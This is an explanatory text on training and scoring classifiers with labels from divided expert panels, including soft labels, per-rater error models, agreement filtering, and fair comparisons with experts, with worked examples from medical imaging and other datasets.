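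| None of the classes fits | Experts choose "none of these" and describe what they see | Add a class if there are enough such images. Otherwise remove them and publish the number. | Show the program some of these images to see what it calls them. |
| Nobody knows, because the label came from software or an old dataset | The individual ratings or reasons are missing | Have experts look at a sample for each finding before choosing a policy. | Score the program twice, with "uncertain" as yes and as no. |

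## Training a classifier on the panel's labels

After deciding how to handle uncertain answers, as CheXpert did with its five policies, a team can train a classifier. The same ratings can produce classifiers whose outputs mean quite different things.

| Approach | What the classifier learns to output | Ratings it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the majority label | The panel's most common answer, usually with more confidence than the panel had | Enough to produce one label per image |
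| Train on the reference distribution | The share of experts who would give each answer, or the probability of each answer if the labels are probabilities | Several per image, preferably many |
| Drop disputed images or give them less weight | The majority answer, learned mainly from clear images | At least two per image |
| Train one classifier with an error table for each expert | The probability of each true answer | Many per expert, with a code for the expert; one per image can be enough |
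| Train one classifier per expert and combine them | Each expert's likely answer, then a vote or average | Enough from every expert to train a separate classifier |

### How the loss treats a divided panel

Training reduces the gap between a classifier's output and the label, known as the loss, which most teams measure with a formula called cross-entropy. If the label gives "present" a probability of p and the classifier's output is q, then

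loss = −[p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

A hard label sets p to 1 or 0, which removes one of the two terms, while a soft label keeps both. With more than two classes, there is one term per class.

Suppose 60 percent of a panel says "present" about an image and 40 percent says "absent".

| Classifier's output for "present" | Loss with the soft label (0.6) | Loss with the majority label (1) |
|---|---|---|
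| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 0.80 | 0.778 | 0.223 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.010 |

The loss is lowest at an output of 0.6 with the soft label, but with the majority label it keeps falling as the output approaches 1. Training on the majority label therefore pushes the classifier towards a confident prediction for an image that divided the panel.

When the panel disagrees on an image, giving that image less weight still trains the classifier towards an output of 1 for the majority label. At one-fifth the weight of a unanimous image, the push is weaker, but the loss is still lowest at 1.

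In practice, a classifier learns from many similar images, which moderates the effect. For example, a classifier might be unable to tell apart a large group of images, each of which 60 percent of all experts would call "present". If three experts rate each image, the majority label is "present" for 65 percent of the images, so the classifier learns to output about 0.65. With 51 experts per image, the majority label is "present" for 93 percent. Adding experts therefore makes the vote shares more accurate but makes a classifier trained on majority labels more overconfident about these images.

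A team can check whether the classifier has learned which images are doubtful by comparing its average confidence on unanimous and disputed images that it did not see in training. If the two averages are nearly the same, it probably has not learned this.

### Why three votes make a noisy soft label

A soft label from three experts can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so it can't record a 60/40 split. For an image that 60 percent of experts would call "present", the label is 1 about 22 percent of the time, 2/3 about 43 percent, 1/3 about 29 percent and 0 about 6 percent. On 28 percent of such images the three experts all agree, so the soft label is the same as a hard one, and on 35 percent the label favours "absent".

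These errors average out over many similar images, but a large network can memorise individual images along with their errors. The statistical methods described earlier move the shares towards the middle, which at least prevents three matching votes from being treated as certain.

*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) tests another remedy, which is to show the network one vote at a time. If three experts said "present" and two said "absent", the network sees the image with each of the five votes in turn, one per pass through the training images. On average, this pushes the network in the same direction as a soft label of 0.6, but the target varies across passes.

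Researchers simulated small panels by drawing votes at random from a collection with about 51 votes per image, then measured the cross-entropy between the network's outputs and the full set of votes on other images.

| Votes per image | Ordinary soft labels | One vote at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.524 |

Training on one vote at a time did better for every panel size, but the researchers ran each comparison only five times, and none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. Soft labels from five votes also did much better than majority labels from the full set of votes, which gave a loss of 0.728. A noisy soft label can therefore be more useful than a reliable majority label for predicting how people will split.

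### The evidence for soft labels

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh used CIFAR-10H, which is also the source of the 51 answers per image that Collins and colleagues compared with their six. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) built this collection from 511,400 answers that 2,571 online workers gave about 10,000 photographs. They trained eight network designs on these photographs, once with the original hard labels and once with the vote shares, and tested them on other images.

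On 50,000 photographs of the same kind, soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 percent. On a harder set, which included gazelles in the "deer" class and zebras in the "horse" class, they raised it from 49.4 to 51.4 percent. The loss fell proportionally more, from 0.7 to 0.5 on the ordinary photographs and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the harder ones. The networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

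Part of such a gain could come from asking more people. If the original label is wrong and most of 51 people choose the right class, their majority label is better than the original even without soft labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) separated the effect of new ratings from the effect of soft labels by training networks on the original labels, on new majority labels, and on soft labels from the same new ratings. The images were handwritten digits and computer-generated digits that blend two numerals, and about six people rated each one.

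For the blended digits, the new ratings changed the top label on about a third of the images. On images that all the raters agreed on, the new majority labels raised accuracy by 9 to 15 percentage points, depending on the network. Soft labels added another 4 to 7 points on both agreed and disputed images. For the handwritten digits, whose original labels were already good, new majority labels made little difference and soft labels added 1 to 5 points.

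Soft labels had a clearer effect on confidence. They lowered one network's confidence mainly on the blended digits that people had disagreed about. On those digits, the network gave the reference label an average probability of 0.73 after training on majority labels and 0.61 after training on soft labels. On the undisputed digits, the averages were 0.92 and 0.89.

The networks were small, the images were simple, and soft labels did not always improve accuracy. On disputed handwritten digits, the simplest network scored 61.5 percent with majority labels and 60.5 percent with one version of the soft labels, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

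Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also compared soft labels with methods that need no extra ratings. They trained on 8,000 of the CIFAR-10H photographs and tested on the other 2,000. Label smoothing lowers the certainty of every label by the same amount, whether or not the raters agreed. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportion. The table also gives each method's calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right.

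| Training method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 85.7% | 0.070 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.060 |
| Soft labels from about 51 people | 86.9% | 0.019 |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 0.098 |

A team that only wants a more accurate classifier might do better using mixup than paying for fifty more ratings per image. Soft labels are worth the cost when someone will use the probabilities, for example to decide which scans a specialist should check.

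### When the votes split because the raters are unsure of the subject

Soft labels helped much less with *dopanim*, a collection of animal photographs. Herde, Huseljic and colleagues chose 15 species in four groups of lookalikes, such as jaguars, leopards and cheetahs. They took the photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, and several of its users had confirmed the species in each one. Twenty student assistants then gave over 52,000 ratings to about 10,500 of the photographs, roughly five per image, and were right about 67 percent of the time.

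The classifier trained on majority labels identified 77.8 percent of the test animals correctly, and the one trained on soft labels identified 78.4 percent. Soft labels gave a higher calibration error, 0.20 compared with 0.09 for majority labels.

This is probably because the votes mean different things in the two collections. The people who rated CIFAR-10H were right 95 percent of the time, so when they split, the tiny photograph was usually hard to make out. The students often split over a clear photograph because some of them did not know the species. If 60 percent of them correctly label a clear photograph of a jaguar, a soft label trains the classifier to give "jaguar" a probability of 0.6, although a zoologist would have no doubt.

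Herde and colleagues had also asked the students how likely each species was. Weighting the votes by these answers raised the accuracy of the soft-label classifier by 1.0 percentage point.

### Learning the experts' errors during training

Modelling each rater's errors worked better on *dopanim*. In the simplest version, the classifier estimates the probability of each species, and an error table for each rater converts these probabilities into a prediction of that rater's answer. Training compares the prediction with the rater's actual answer and adjusts the classifier and the tables together.

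Suppose the classifier gives a photograph an 80 percent chance of showing a jaguar, and that one student recognises 70 percent of jaguars but also says "jaguar" for 20 percent of other animals in the group. The predicted chance that this student says "jaguar" is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.60. The classifier can therefore be fairly sure of the species and still fit votes that split 60/40. After training, the team discards the tables of students' error rates and keeps the classifier.

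| Training method | Accuracy with one rating per image | Accuracy with about five |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 71.9% | 77.8% |
| Soft label | 71.9% | 78.4% |
| Only images with at least 70% agreement | 71.9% | 78.9% |
| geo-reg-f (an error table for each rater) | 76.9% | 81.4% |
| annot-mix (error tables that also depend on the image) | 78.2% | 82.2% |
| True species labels | 87.1% | 87.1% |

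The first three methods are identical when each image has only one rating. In that case, annot-mix was about as accurate as a majority vote of five ratings. This is possible because the network recognises similar photographs, so it can compare raters who never saw the same photograph.

Annot-mix had the highest accuracy on all seven versions of the collection that Herde and colleagues tested, including some they had deliberately filled with wrong answers. Their group developed annot-mix, and it also uses a form of mixup, so not all of its lead comes from modelling the raters. But geo-reg-f, developed by other researchers and without mixup, achieved most of the same gain.

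Other methods of this kind did worse. One called cl scored 73.9 percent with about five ratings, below the plain majority vote, and its results varied widely between runs. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) reports that, on Indian traffic images, models trained on majority labels did better than models trained on labels from STAPLE, the algorithm used for Gleason2019, which estimates annotators' reliability before training. The annotators had started from existing labels and changed the class in only about 7 percent of cases, so they probably shared many mistakes, which makes reliability hard to estimate.

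Opinions about picture quality have no true answer, so a team can give one network a separate output for each rater. Each output learns to predict that rater's labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes this design for subjective judgements of text.

### Training only on the images that people agree about

In *dopanim*, dropping images with less than 70 percent agreement helped slightly because it removed many wrong labels and left plenty of photographs. A study of galaxies shows that the same approach can go wrong.

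In *Deep learning from the crowd*, Sucar, del Burgo and Serrano-Pérez (2026) used data from Galaxy Zoo 1, in which nearly 100,000 volunteers sorted telescope images into six classes, with about 38 votes per image. The researchers measured agreement on each image by squaring each class's share of the votes and summing the squares, which gives roughly the chance that two random votes match. A unanimous image scores 1 and a 60/40 split scores 0.52. They trained the same network on several sets of images, each with a different minimum level of agreement, and used the most common answer as the label.

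| Agreement required for training | Training images | Mergers among them | Accuracy on test images that meet the same requirement | Accuracy on all test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unanimous) | 6,166 | 6 | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| At least 0.9 | 21,410 | 22 | 99.7% | 74.0% |
| At least 0.7 | 108,031 | 262 | 99.8% | 85.8% |
| At least 0.5 | 230,593 | 1,385 | 99.2% | 89.5% |
| At least 0.3 | 397,476 | 5,884 | 93.1% | 90.9% |

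Sucar and colleagues conclude that higher agreement produces better models. This conclusion fits the tests that leave out disputed galaxies, but accuracy on all the test images rises every time they relax the agreement requirement. The network that scored 99.0 percent with disputed galaxies left out would be right on only about 69 percent of an unfiltered collection.

The comparison can't show how much of this is due to the missing difficult galaxies and how much to the smaller training sets. Training on 6,166 galaxies chosen at random from all levels of agreement would have helped separate the two effects. The labels of the most disputed galaxies are also doubtful, because the most common answer may have received less than half the votes.

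The strict requirement cut mergers (colliding galaxies) from 1.5 percent of the training images to 0.1 percent, because volunteers rarely agreed unanimously on them. The matching test set contained only two mergers among 1,928 images, so a network that missed both would have lost 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. When a team filters its training images, it should count each class before and after, then check how many examples of each class the classifier finds in an unfiltered test set.

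### Training a separate model on each expert

A team can train one model per expert and combine the models' predictions by vote. Each model needs enough images labelled by its expert. Comparing the models can reveal which experts' labelling habits affect the results.

In *On the objectivity, reliability, and validity of deep learning enabled bioimage analyses* (2020), Segebarth, Griebel and colleagues had five experts outline glowing cell nuclei in 36 microscope images of mouse brains. The nuclei glowed because of a marker for a protein linked to brain activity, and faint ones were hard to distinguish from the background. The researchers trained four models on each expert's outlines and 36 models on a STAPLE consensus of all five experts' outlines. They also combined the consensus models into ensembles of four to reduce the effect of random differences that arise in training.

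They then used all the models to compare mice that had learned to fear a place with mice that had not. In one brain region, every consensus model found that the nuclei were significantly brighter after the mice had revisited the place. None of the four models trained on expert 1's labels found a significant increase. These models had learned expert 1's way of marking nuclei, which changed the biological result. A laboratory that had used only expert 1's labels would have reported no effect, without knowing that another expert's labels would have shown one.

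Across 30 comparisons between groups of mice, no model trained on a single expert's labels matched the majority conclusion every time. But a vote among the 20 single-expert models and a vote among the consensus models agreed on statistical significance in all 30. Combining the experts after training worked as well as combining their labels beforehand, at least for these yes-or-no conclusions. The ensembles gave the most consistent estimates of effect size. The study had no independent measurement of each nucleus, so these results are evidence of consistency more than of accuracy.

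### When one expert supplies most of the ratings

A classifier trained on a panel's labels can learn mostly one expert's habits if that expert rated most of the images. Suppose five experts divide up 10,000 images so that each image gets one rating, and one expert rates 7,000 of them. This expert calls borderline images "present" 80 percent of the time, and the other four do so 40 percent of the time. The classifier learns to output 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.68, for borderline images. If all five had rated equal numbers, it would have learned 0.48. With a threshold of 0.5, the uneven split changes the classifier's answer for these images from "absent" to "present".

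A test set with the same mix of ratings would not reveal that the classifier had learned the prolific expert's threshold, because that expert would also have supplied most of the test labels. The team can check by asking all five experts to rate the same few hundred test images and comparing the classifier's labels with each expert's. If the classifier agrees with the prolific expert much more often than with the others, it has probably learned that person's threshold.

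It is better to limit the number of ratings per expert before the work begins than to give every expert equal total weight in training afterwards. If the four less prolific experts rated 750 images each, equal weighting would make each of their ratings count about nine times as much as one from the prolific expert, which would also magnify the effect of their mistakes.

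## Scoring a classifier against the panel's labels

A classifier's score is usually a single number, such as 85 percent agreement with the panel's labels. That score depends on the panel as well as the classifier, because no classifier can reliably match a label that a different group of experts might have reversed.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Suppose five radiologists split three to two over an X-ray, and the majority's answer becomes the reference label. If the five are typical of the profession, a sixth radiologist with the same training has about a 60 percent chance of agreeing with the majority. On a large set of such X-rays, this competent radiologist would score about 60 percent.

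Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, treat each of an expert's answers as the toss of a biased coin that lands on the majority's side with probability p. The expert's expected accuracy is then p. On a test of N images, chance typically moves the score up or down by

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ N)

which is about 5 percentage points for 100 images and a p of 0.6. An expert's chance of matching the label on at least 80 of those 100 images is about 1 in 60,000. If p is 0.9, the chance is more than 99 percent.

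Someone who guesses at random scores about 50 percent in both cases. An expert is therefore 40 points ahead of a guesser when p is 0.9 but only 10 points ahead when p is 0.6, and chance can easily hide a 10-point gap on a small test.

The ceiling is a little higher for a classifier, because it can learn which answer is more popular and give it every time. If 60 percent of all experts would call each image in a group of similar images "present", a panel of five would label 68 percent of the images "present", so a classifier that always says "present" scores 68 percent. No program can do better unless it can predict how those five people will vote. An outside expert, who says "present" 60 percent of the time, scores 54 percent (0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.32). The expert's score is below 60 percent because the panel's majority sometimes holds the minority view in the profession.

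With a panel of 51, the classifier's best expected score rises to 93 percent, but the outside expert's expected score rises only to 59 percent. A classifier can therefore outscore individual experts on disputed images without detecting anything they missed.

### Results by level of agreement

Elangovan and colleagues checked their model on the 500 test X-rays in Stanford's CheXpert collection. Five radiologists had independently judged each X-ray for nine findings, and their majority vote set the labels. Three other radiologists had read the same X-rays. The researchers also put a yes-or-no question about each finding to four general-purpose AI models from 2025 and 2026: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.1. They then grouped the results by how much the five radiologists had agreed.

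The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a reader's "present" answers that match the label, and recall is the share of the "present" labels that the reader finds. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high.

Where the five radiologists agreed, the other three had an average F1 of 0.89. Where the five split three to two, the average was 0.55. These averages cover different findings, because the first leaves out four that were present in fewer than 10 percent of the unanimous images. Including them lowers it to 0.71. For the same five findings at both levels, F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.63. Average accuracy over all nine findings fell from 95 to 63 percent, close to the 60 percent that the coin model predicts for a three-to-two split.

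Rare findings complicate F1 because a few false alarms can outnumber the real cases. If m is the share of images labelled "present", the coin model gives

expected F1 = 2mp ÷ (2mp + 1 − p)

An expert who agrees with the majority 90 percent of the time has an accuracy of 90 percent however many images are positive, but can expect an F1 of 0.90 if half of them are, 0.64 if one in ten is, and 0.15 if one in a hundred is.

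The table shows the results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

| How the five radiologists voted | Images | F1: other radiologists | F1: Gemini 3 | F1: GPT-5.1 | Accuracy: other radiologists | Accuracy: Gemini 3 | Accuracy: GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five to none | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| Four to one | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
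| Three to two | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| All images | 500 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 93% | 72% | 72% |

On the unanimous images, the radiologists scored much higher than the models. On the most disputed ones, the radiologists' F1 fell to 0.72, below the four models' average of 0.76. A test made up mostly of disputed images would have made the models appear better than radiologists at reading these X-rays.

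The apparent win depends on only 50 images and on the choice of F1. The panel's majority had labelled 58 percent of those images "present", so a program that always answered "present" would have had a precision of 0.58, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.73, which is higher than the radiologists' F1. The radiologists had higher accuracy, by 5 to 7 percentage points, although on 50 images a gap of that size could also be chance.

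The results for enlarged hearts have a different problem, which is that only 6 of the 162 unanimous images showed one. Over all 500 images, Gemini 3 had an F1 of 0.66 and the radiologists 0.68. On the unanimous images, the scores were 0.35 and 0.70. Gemini 3's scores imply that it found four of the six enlarged hearts and raised 13 false alarms, so a few different answers would have changed its F1 considerably. Accuracy showed a gap even over all 500 images, at 75 percent for Gemini 3 and 81 percent for the radiologists.

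Disagreement among the experts can also hide differences between models. Gemini 2.5 appeared slightly better than Gemini 3 on the images that split the panel three to two, but clearly worse on those where the panel was unanimous.

The researchers found a similar pattern in about 200,000 results from a breast-screening programme, in which two doctors had read each mammogram and a third opinion settled disagreements. The classifier's accuracy was 42 percentage points below a simulated doctor's where the two doctors had agreed, and 25 points below where they had not. This evidence is weaker than the X-ray evidence because the researchers simulated the doctor by picking at random from the answers that had set the labels, so the simulated doctor always scored 100 percent when those answers agreed.

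Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement whenever even experts score poorly. The report should give the number of images at each level, the share labelled "present" and the number of experts who voted. For yes-or-no tasks, they would not draw conclusions about a model from the overall score alone if it is below 80 percent.

This advice is sound, but a unanimous vote does not prove that all experts would agree. If 80 percent of all experts would call an image "absent", a panel of five will agree on that label 33 percent of the time. The top group therefore includes some images that other experts would dispute. In the X-ray study, the three outside radiologists disagreed with the unanimous label about 5 percent of the time. Elangovan and colleagues allow for this by using 0.97 instead of 1 when they calculate the expected scores for the top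 group.

The unanimous images are easier to classify, so a team that uses them for its headline result makes the same mistake as one that removes disputed images from the test. It should publish the results for every level of agreement side by side.

The coin model also assumes that the labels came from a vote. If they came from biopsies, an expert who sided with the minority may be right, and the disputed images may be the best ones for distinguishing good readers from poor ones.

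### Ranking scores that use the vote shares

Splitting the results into groups leaves few images in each. A team can instead score all the images together, using each one's vote share. Stutz and colleagues did this for skin conditions, using uncertainty-adjusted accuracy to score a classifier's chosen answers. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) uses vote shares to score the order in which a classifier ranks the images.

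The best-known ranking score, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), compares positive images with negative ones, so every image has to go in one group or the other. An image that 60 percent of experts called "present" then counts as fully positive, and one that 40 percent did counts as fully negative.

The soft version treats the first image as 0.6 positive and 0.4 negative. The calculation has three steps:

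1. Rank the images by the classifier's output, highest first.
2. For every pair, multiply the higher-ranked image's share of "present" votes by the lower-ranked image's share of "absent" votes.
3. Add up the results and divide by the total of all the "present" shares times the total of all the "absent" shares.

If a classifier ranks four images with "present" shares of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0 in that order, the six pairs contribute 0.4, 0.6, 1, 0.36, 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 3.36. The "present" shares add up to 2, and so do the "absent" shares, so the soft AUROC is 3.36 ÷ (2 × 2), or 0.84.

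If the classifier swaps the middle two images, their pair contributes 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, instead of 0.36. The other pairs contribute the same as before, and the score falls to 0.79.

| "Present" shares in the classifier's order | AUROC | Soft AUROC | Average precision | Soft average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 1, 0.4, 0.6, 0 (middle two swapped) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
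| 0, 0.6, 0.4, 1 (outer two swapped) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Swapping the two disputed images lowers the ordinary AUROC by 0.25 but the soft AUROC by only 0.05. The smaller drop seems fair, since the experts hardly distinguished between those images. Swapping the two undisputed images lowers both scores by 0.75.

Average precision, the other score in the table, works down the ranking from the top. At each positive image, it records the share of images so far that are positive, then averages those shares. The soft version replaces the yes-or-no labels with each image's share of "present" votes and weights each image by that share.

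A soft score can be well below 1 even when the ranking is perfect. In the example, no ranking could have a soft AUROC above 0.84. Part of the shortfall comes from the dissenting votes, and the rest arises because the divisor includes each image paired with itself, while the sum counts only pairs of different images. Lionetti and colleagues also print a formula that includes these self-pairs in the sum, which gives 0.96 and 0.91 for the first two rankings. The drop from the first ranking to the second is 0.05 with either formula, but scores from one can't be compared with scores from the other. A team should name the formula it used and report the score for a perfect ranking next to the classifier's.

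Lionetti and colleagues compared four well-known image-recognition networks on 13 tasks to see whether the choice of score matters in practice. Three tasks involved describing skin lesions and ten finding abnormalities on chest X-rays. Switching from the ordinary to the soft version of the score changed which network came first in 4 tasks for AUROC and in 5 for average precision.

They also rescored ten entries from a public CheXpert competition. For enlarged hearts, the entry with the best AUROC dropped to sixth on the soft version, and the fourth-placed entry rose to first. But the two entries were only 0.004 apart on each measure, scoring 0.947 and 0.943 on the ordinary AUROC and 0.832 and 0.836 on the soft one. When entries are this close, neither score gives a good reason to choose one over the other.

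Because a change of winner does not show which score is better, the researchers tested how much each ranking of the networks depended on which experts happened to vote. They redrew every image's votes at random from its existing ones, ranked the networks again and repeated this 1,000 times. They report significance tests for nine tasks. Rankings by soft average precision were significantly more stable than rankings by ordinary average precision on eight of them, while rankings by soft AUROC were significantly more stable than rankings by ordinary AUROC on only three. The case for the soft version is therefore much stronger for average precision than for AUROC, although a stable ranking can still be wrong if the experts share a mistake.

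Soft ranking scores, like ordinary ones, depend only on the order of the images, so halving all of a classifier's probabilities would not change its score. A team that plans to use the probabilities should also measure calibration or cross-entropy.

A single score also doesn't show how much a classifier's output varies among images with the same split of votes. For judgements such as facial beauty, Prijatelj and colleagues estimate this variation with a second statistical model, which learns what outputs the classifier tends to give for each split. Drawing many outputs from this model gives a range for any score.

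### Comparing a classifier with people

Studies often report that a classifier "matches" or "exceeds" experts. The comparison is unfair if the experts being scored also helped set the labels, as they did in the study by Sampson and colleagues.

If three experts are each right 80 percent of the time and make mistakes independently, each expert matches the panel's majority label 84 percent of the time, which is more often than the expert is right. An expert disagrees with the majority only when the other two agree on a different label. This happens when the expert is wrong and the other two are right (0.2 × 0.64), or when the expert is right and the other two are wrong (0.8 × 0.04), which adds up to 16 percent of images.

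An equally accurate expert from outside the panel matches the majority less often than a panel member does. The majority is right on 89.6 percent of images and the outsider on 80 percent, so they agree with probability 0.896 × 0.8 + 0.104 × 0.2, or about 74 percent. The panel member's rate is 10 points higher only because the member's own vote counts toward the majority.

Each expert's vote counts towards the panel's label, which raises that expert's agreement with it, but a classifier has no vote. Suppose three experts, each right 80 percent of the time, label images yes or no by majority vote, and all mistakes are independent. Each expert would match the label on 84 percent of images. A classifier that was right 90 percent of the time would match it on only 82 percent, and so would seem slightly worse than the experts. It would have to be right about 93 percent of the time to match the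 label as often as they do.

The remedy is to score each expert against labels based only on the other experts' votes, as Smyth and colleagues did with geologists and Foucart and colleagues did with pathologists' annotations.

If a team scores each expert on a panel of four against the majority vote of the other three, it should also score the classifier against each of those four groups of three and average the results. If the experts and the classifier are each right 80 percent of the time, they all score 74 percent. Scoring the classifier against a larger panel would give it an advantage, because a larger panel's majority is right more often. Against a panel of five, the same classifier would score 77 percent.

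If a team leaves one expert out of a panel of three, the remaining two will often disagree, so the team can measure agreement between pairs instead. Two experts who are each right 80 percent of the time agree on 68 percent of images, and an equally good classifier would agree with each of them just as often. A manuscript by Hu, of the US Food and Drug Administration, and co-authors describes a paired test of this general kind that needs no reference standard, for programs that outline structures in scans. The cleanest design, if a team has the resources, is the one in the CheXpert study, where one group of experts set the labels and another competed with the classifier.

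Sometimes the classifier's own output helps determine the labels it is scored against. The commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises a study of a commercial program that reads X-rays of dogs and cats. The study labelled each finding normal or abnormal according to the median assessment of a group that included the radiologists and the program. Each case had fewer than six radiologists on average, so in a close case the program's assessment could make the label agree with it.

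Even a fair comparison can make a classifier look better than it is. In the earlier example of images that 60 percent of experts would call "present", two experts agree on 52 percent of the images (0.6² + 0.4²), while a classifier that labels every image "present" agrees with any one expert on 60 percent. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) also showed, in a large set of simulations, that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with one another, especially when the annotators are inconsistent and apply different rules.

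Elangovan and colleagues reply that such results are unsurprising, since chance can easily move a score by 10 points on a test of 100 disputed images. That is true of small tests, but the classifier in the example above would keep its lead on a million images. It would predict what experts say better than an individual expert could, which is useful when the label is a convention or an opinion. When the label stands for a hidden fact, such as whether a patient has cancer, the lead does not show that the classifier is better at determining that fact.

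### Agreement in place of accuracy

Much of this confusion comes from the word "accuracy", which suggests that the labels are correct. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (Chen, Mermel and Liu, 2021) proposes using the word only when a program is tested against a reference standard, which is the best available way to establish whether a patient has the condition. Doctors, laboratories and regulators decide by opinion and practice what qualifies. It can be a widely accepted gold standard or, if there isn't one, a substitute that closely tracks what happens to patients. Under this proposal, researchers can still test a program against something weaker, but they should then report agreement and avoid words such as "accuracy", "sensitivity" and "specificity".

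Researchers would then report that their program "agreed with the majority of three dermatologists on 82 percent of images" instead of claiming "82 percent accuracy". Readers could see who the program was compared with, how many experts there were and how the researchers combined their answers. They would also be less likely to compare two numbers that measure different things.

*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of programs that detect inflammation around the tips of tooth roots, describes two studies of the same family of commercial programs. Both reported sensitivity, the share of diseased teeth that a program detects. In one, an expert and a trainee set the labels by reading the same 20 X-rays as the program, which had a sensitivity of 92.3 percent. In the other, two root-canal specialists set the labels from three-dimensional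 scans of 339 teeth. The program, working from ordinary X-rays, had a sensitivity of 47.9 percent, compared with 65.3 percent for clinicians.

The review warns that the two studies also differed in their patients, size and design, so the labels may explain only part of the gap. But the first study measured whether the program found what two people could see on an X-ray, while the second measured whether it found disease. Under the proposed rule, the term "sensitivity" would apply only to the second study's result.

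Researchers can still call a panel's labels a reference standard under the rule. "Accuracy" may be a reasonable term if a profession defines a disease grade by how its members read an image and accepts a panel's reading as the best available evidence. "Agreement" is always the better word for opinions about picture quality.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) takes a more optimistic view, treating accuracy against combined human labels as a special case of a lower bound on accuracy against the unseen truth. The reasoning is that a good classifier is marked wrong whenever it is right and the panel is wrong, so its true accuracy should be higher than its score.

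A classifier's score against the panel's labels is a minimum for its true accuracy only if it repeats no more than half of the panel's mistakes. With two possible answers, the classifier gains an undeserved mark each time it repeats a mistake and loses a deserved one each time it avoids one. Suppose a panel mislabels 10 of 100 scans and a classifier matches the panel on the other 90. If it repeats 3 of the mistakes, it scores 93 percent but is right on 97 scans. If it repeats 8, it scores 98 percent but is right on 92. A classifier trained on the same panel's labels is more likely to be in the second position, and the team can find out which one it is in only through an external check.

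### Raters who contradict themselves

The scores so far count every dissenting vote as a real difference of opinion, but experts sometimes give the same image a different label when they see it again. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to estimate how many votes are slips and remove their effect before scoring a classifier.

They define a rater's primary label as the answer that person would give most often if asked about the same item many times, with no memory of earlier answers. The correction needs the probability that any one answer differs from the rater's primary label, which we can call f. If a rater answers a yes-or-no question twice and the answers differ, exactly one of them is a departure from the primary label. The rate at which raters contradict themselves is therefore

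r = 2f × (1 − f)

and solving for f gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) ÷ 2

The researchers applied this to online comments that people had rated as toxic or not. They grouped the comments by how evenly the votes split, because people waver more over borderline cases. When the votes split about 60 to 40, raters who saw a comment twice contradicted themselves 29.1 percent of the time, so f is about 0.18.

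The last step is to correct the vote shares:

corrected share = (observed share − f) ÷ (1 − 2f)

A 60 percent share becomes 65 percent, and a 40 percent share becomes 35. If the less popular answer's share falls below zero, the method sets it to zero, which has the same effect as a majority vote. The classifier then gives one answer per item, and its score is the share of primary labels that match. No classifier can score more than 65 percent on a comment with a corrected split of 65 to 35.

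Gordon and colleagues calculated the best possible scores on several collections, using a hypothetical classifier that always gives the most common answer. By definition, it would match every majority label. On the everyday photographs of CIFAR-10H, it would match 90.1 percent of the individual votes and 91.1 percent of the estimated primary labels. The first figure is puzzling because the raters chose the correct class 95 percent of the time, and the most common answer should match at least as many votes as the correct class does. Still, using the estimated primary labels instead of individual votes raises the score by only one percentage point.

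The choice of labels mattered much more for the online comments. A classifier based on a popular competition entry had an AUROC of 0.973 against the majority labels and 0.726 against the primary labels. Even the imaginary perfect classifier reached only 0.734 against the primary labels. Most of the fall comes from scoring against individuals instead of a majority. Correcting for slips recovered a small part of the loss, as the perfect classifier would have scored 0.697 without it.

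Scoring a classifier's final decision against each expert's primary label also shows how many experts would disagree with that decision. This is a practical advantage over comparing the classifier's probabilities with the vote shares. A classifier that reproduces a 60/40 split exactly gets a perfect score on that comparison, but a hospital must still decide whether to refer the patient.

The researchers checked the method on 577 comments that some raters had each rated at least three times, taking each rater's most frequent answer as their primary label. The correction improved both estimates of the best possible classifier's performance, moving its accuracy 27 percent closer to the value on these primary labels and its AUROC 36 percent closer, but most of the error remained.

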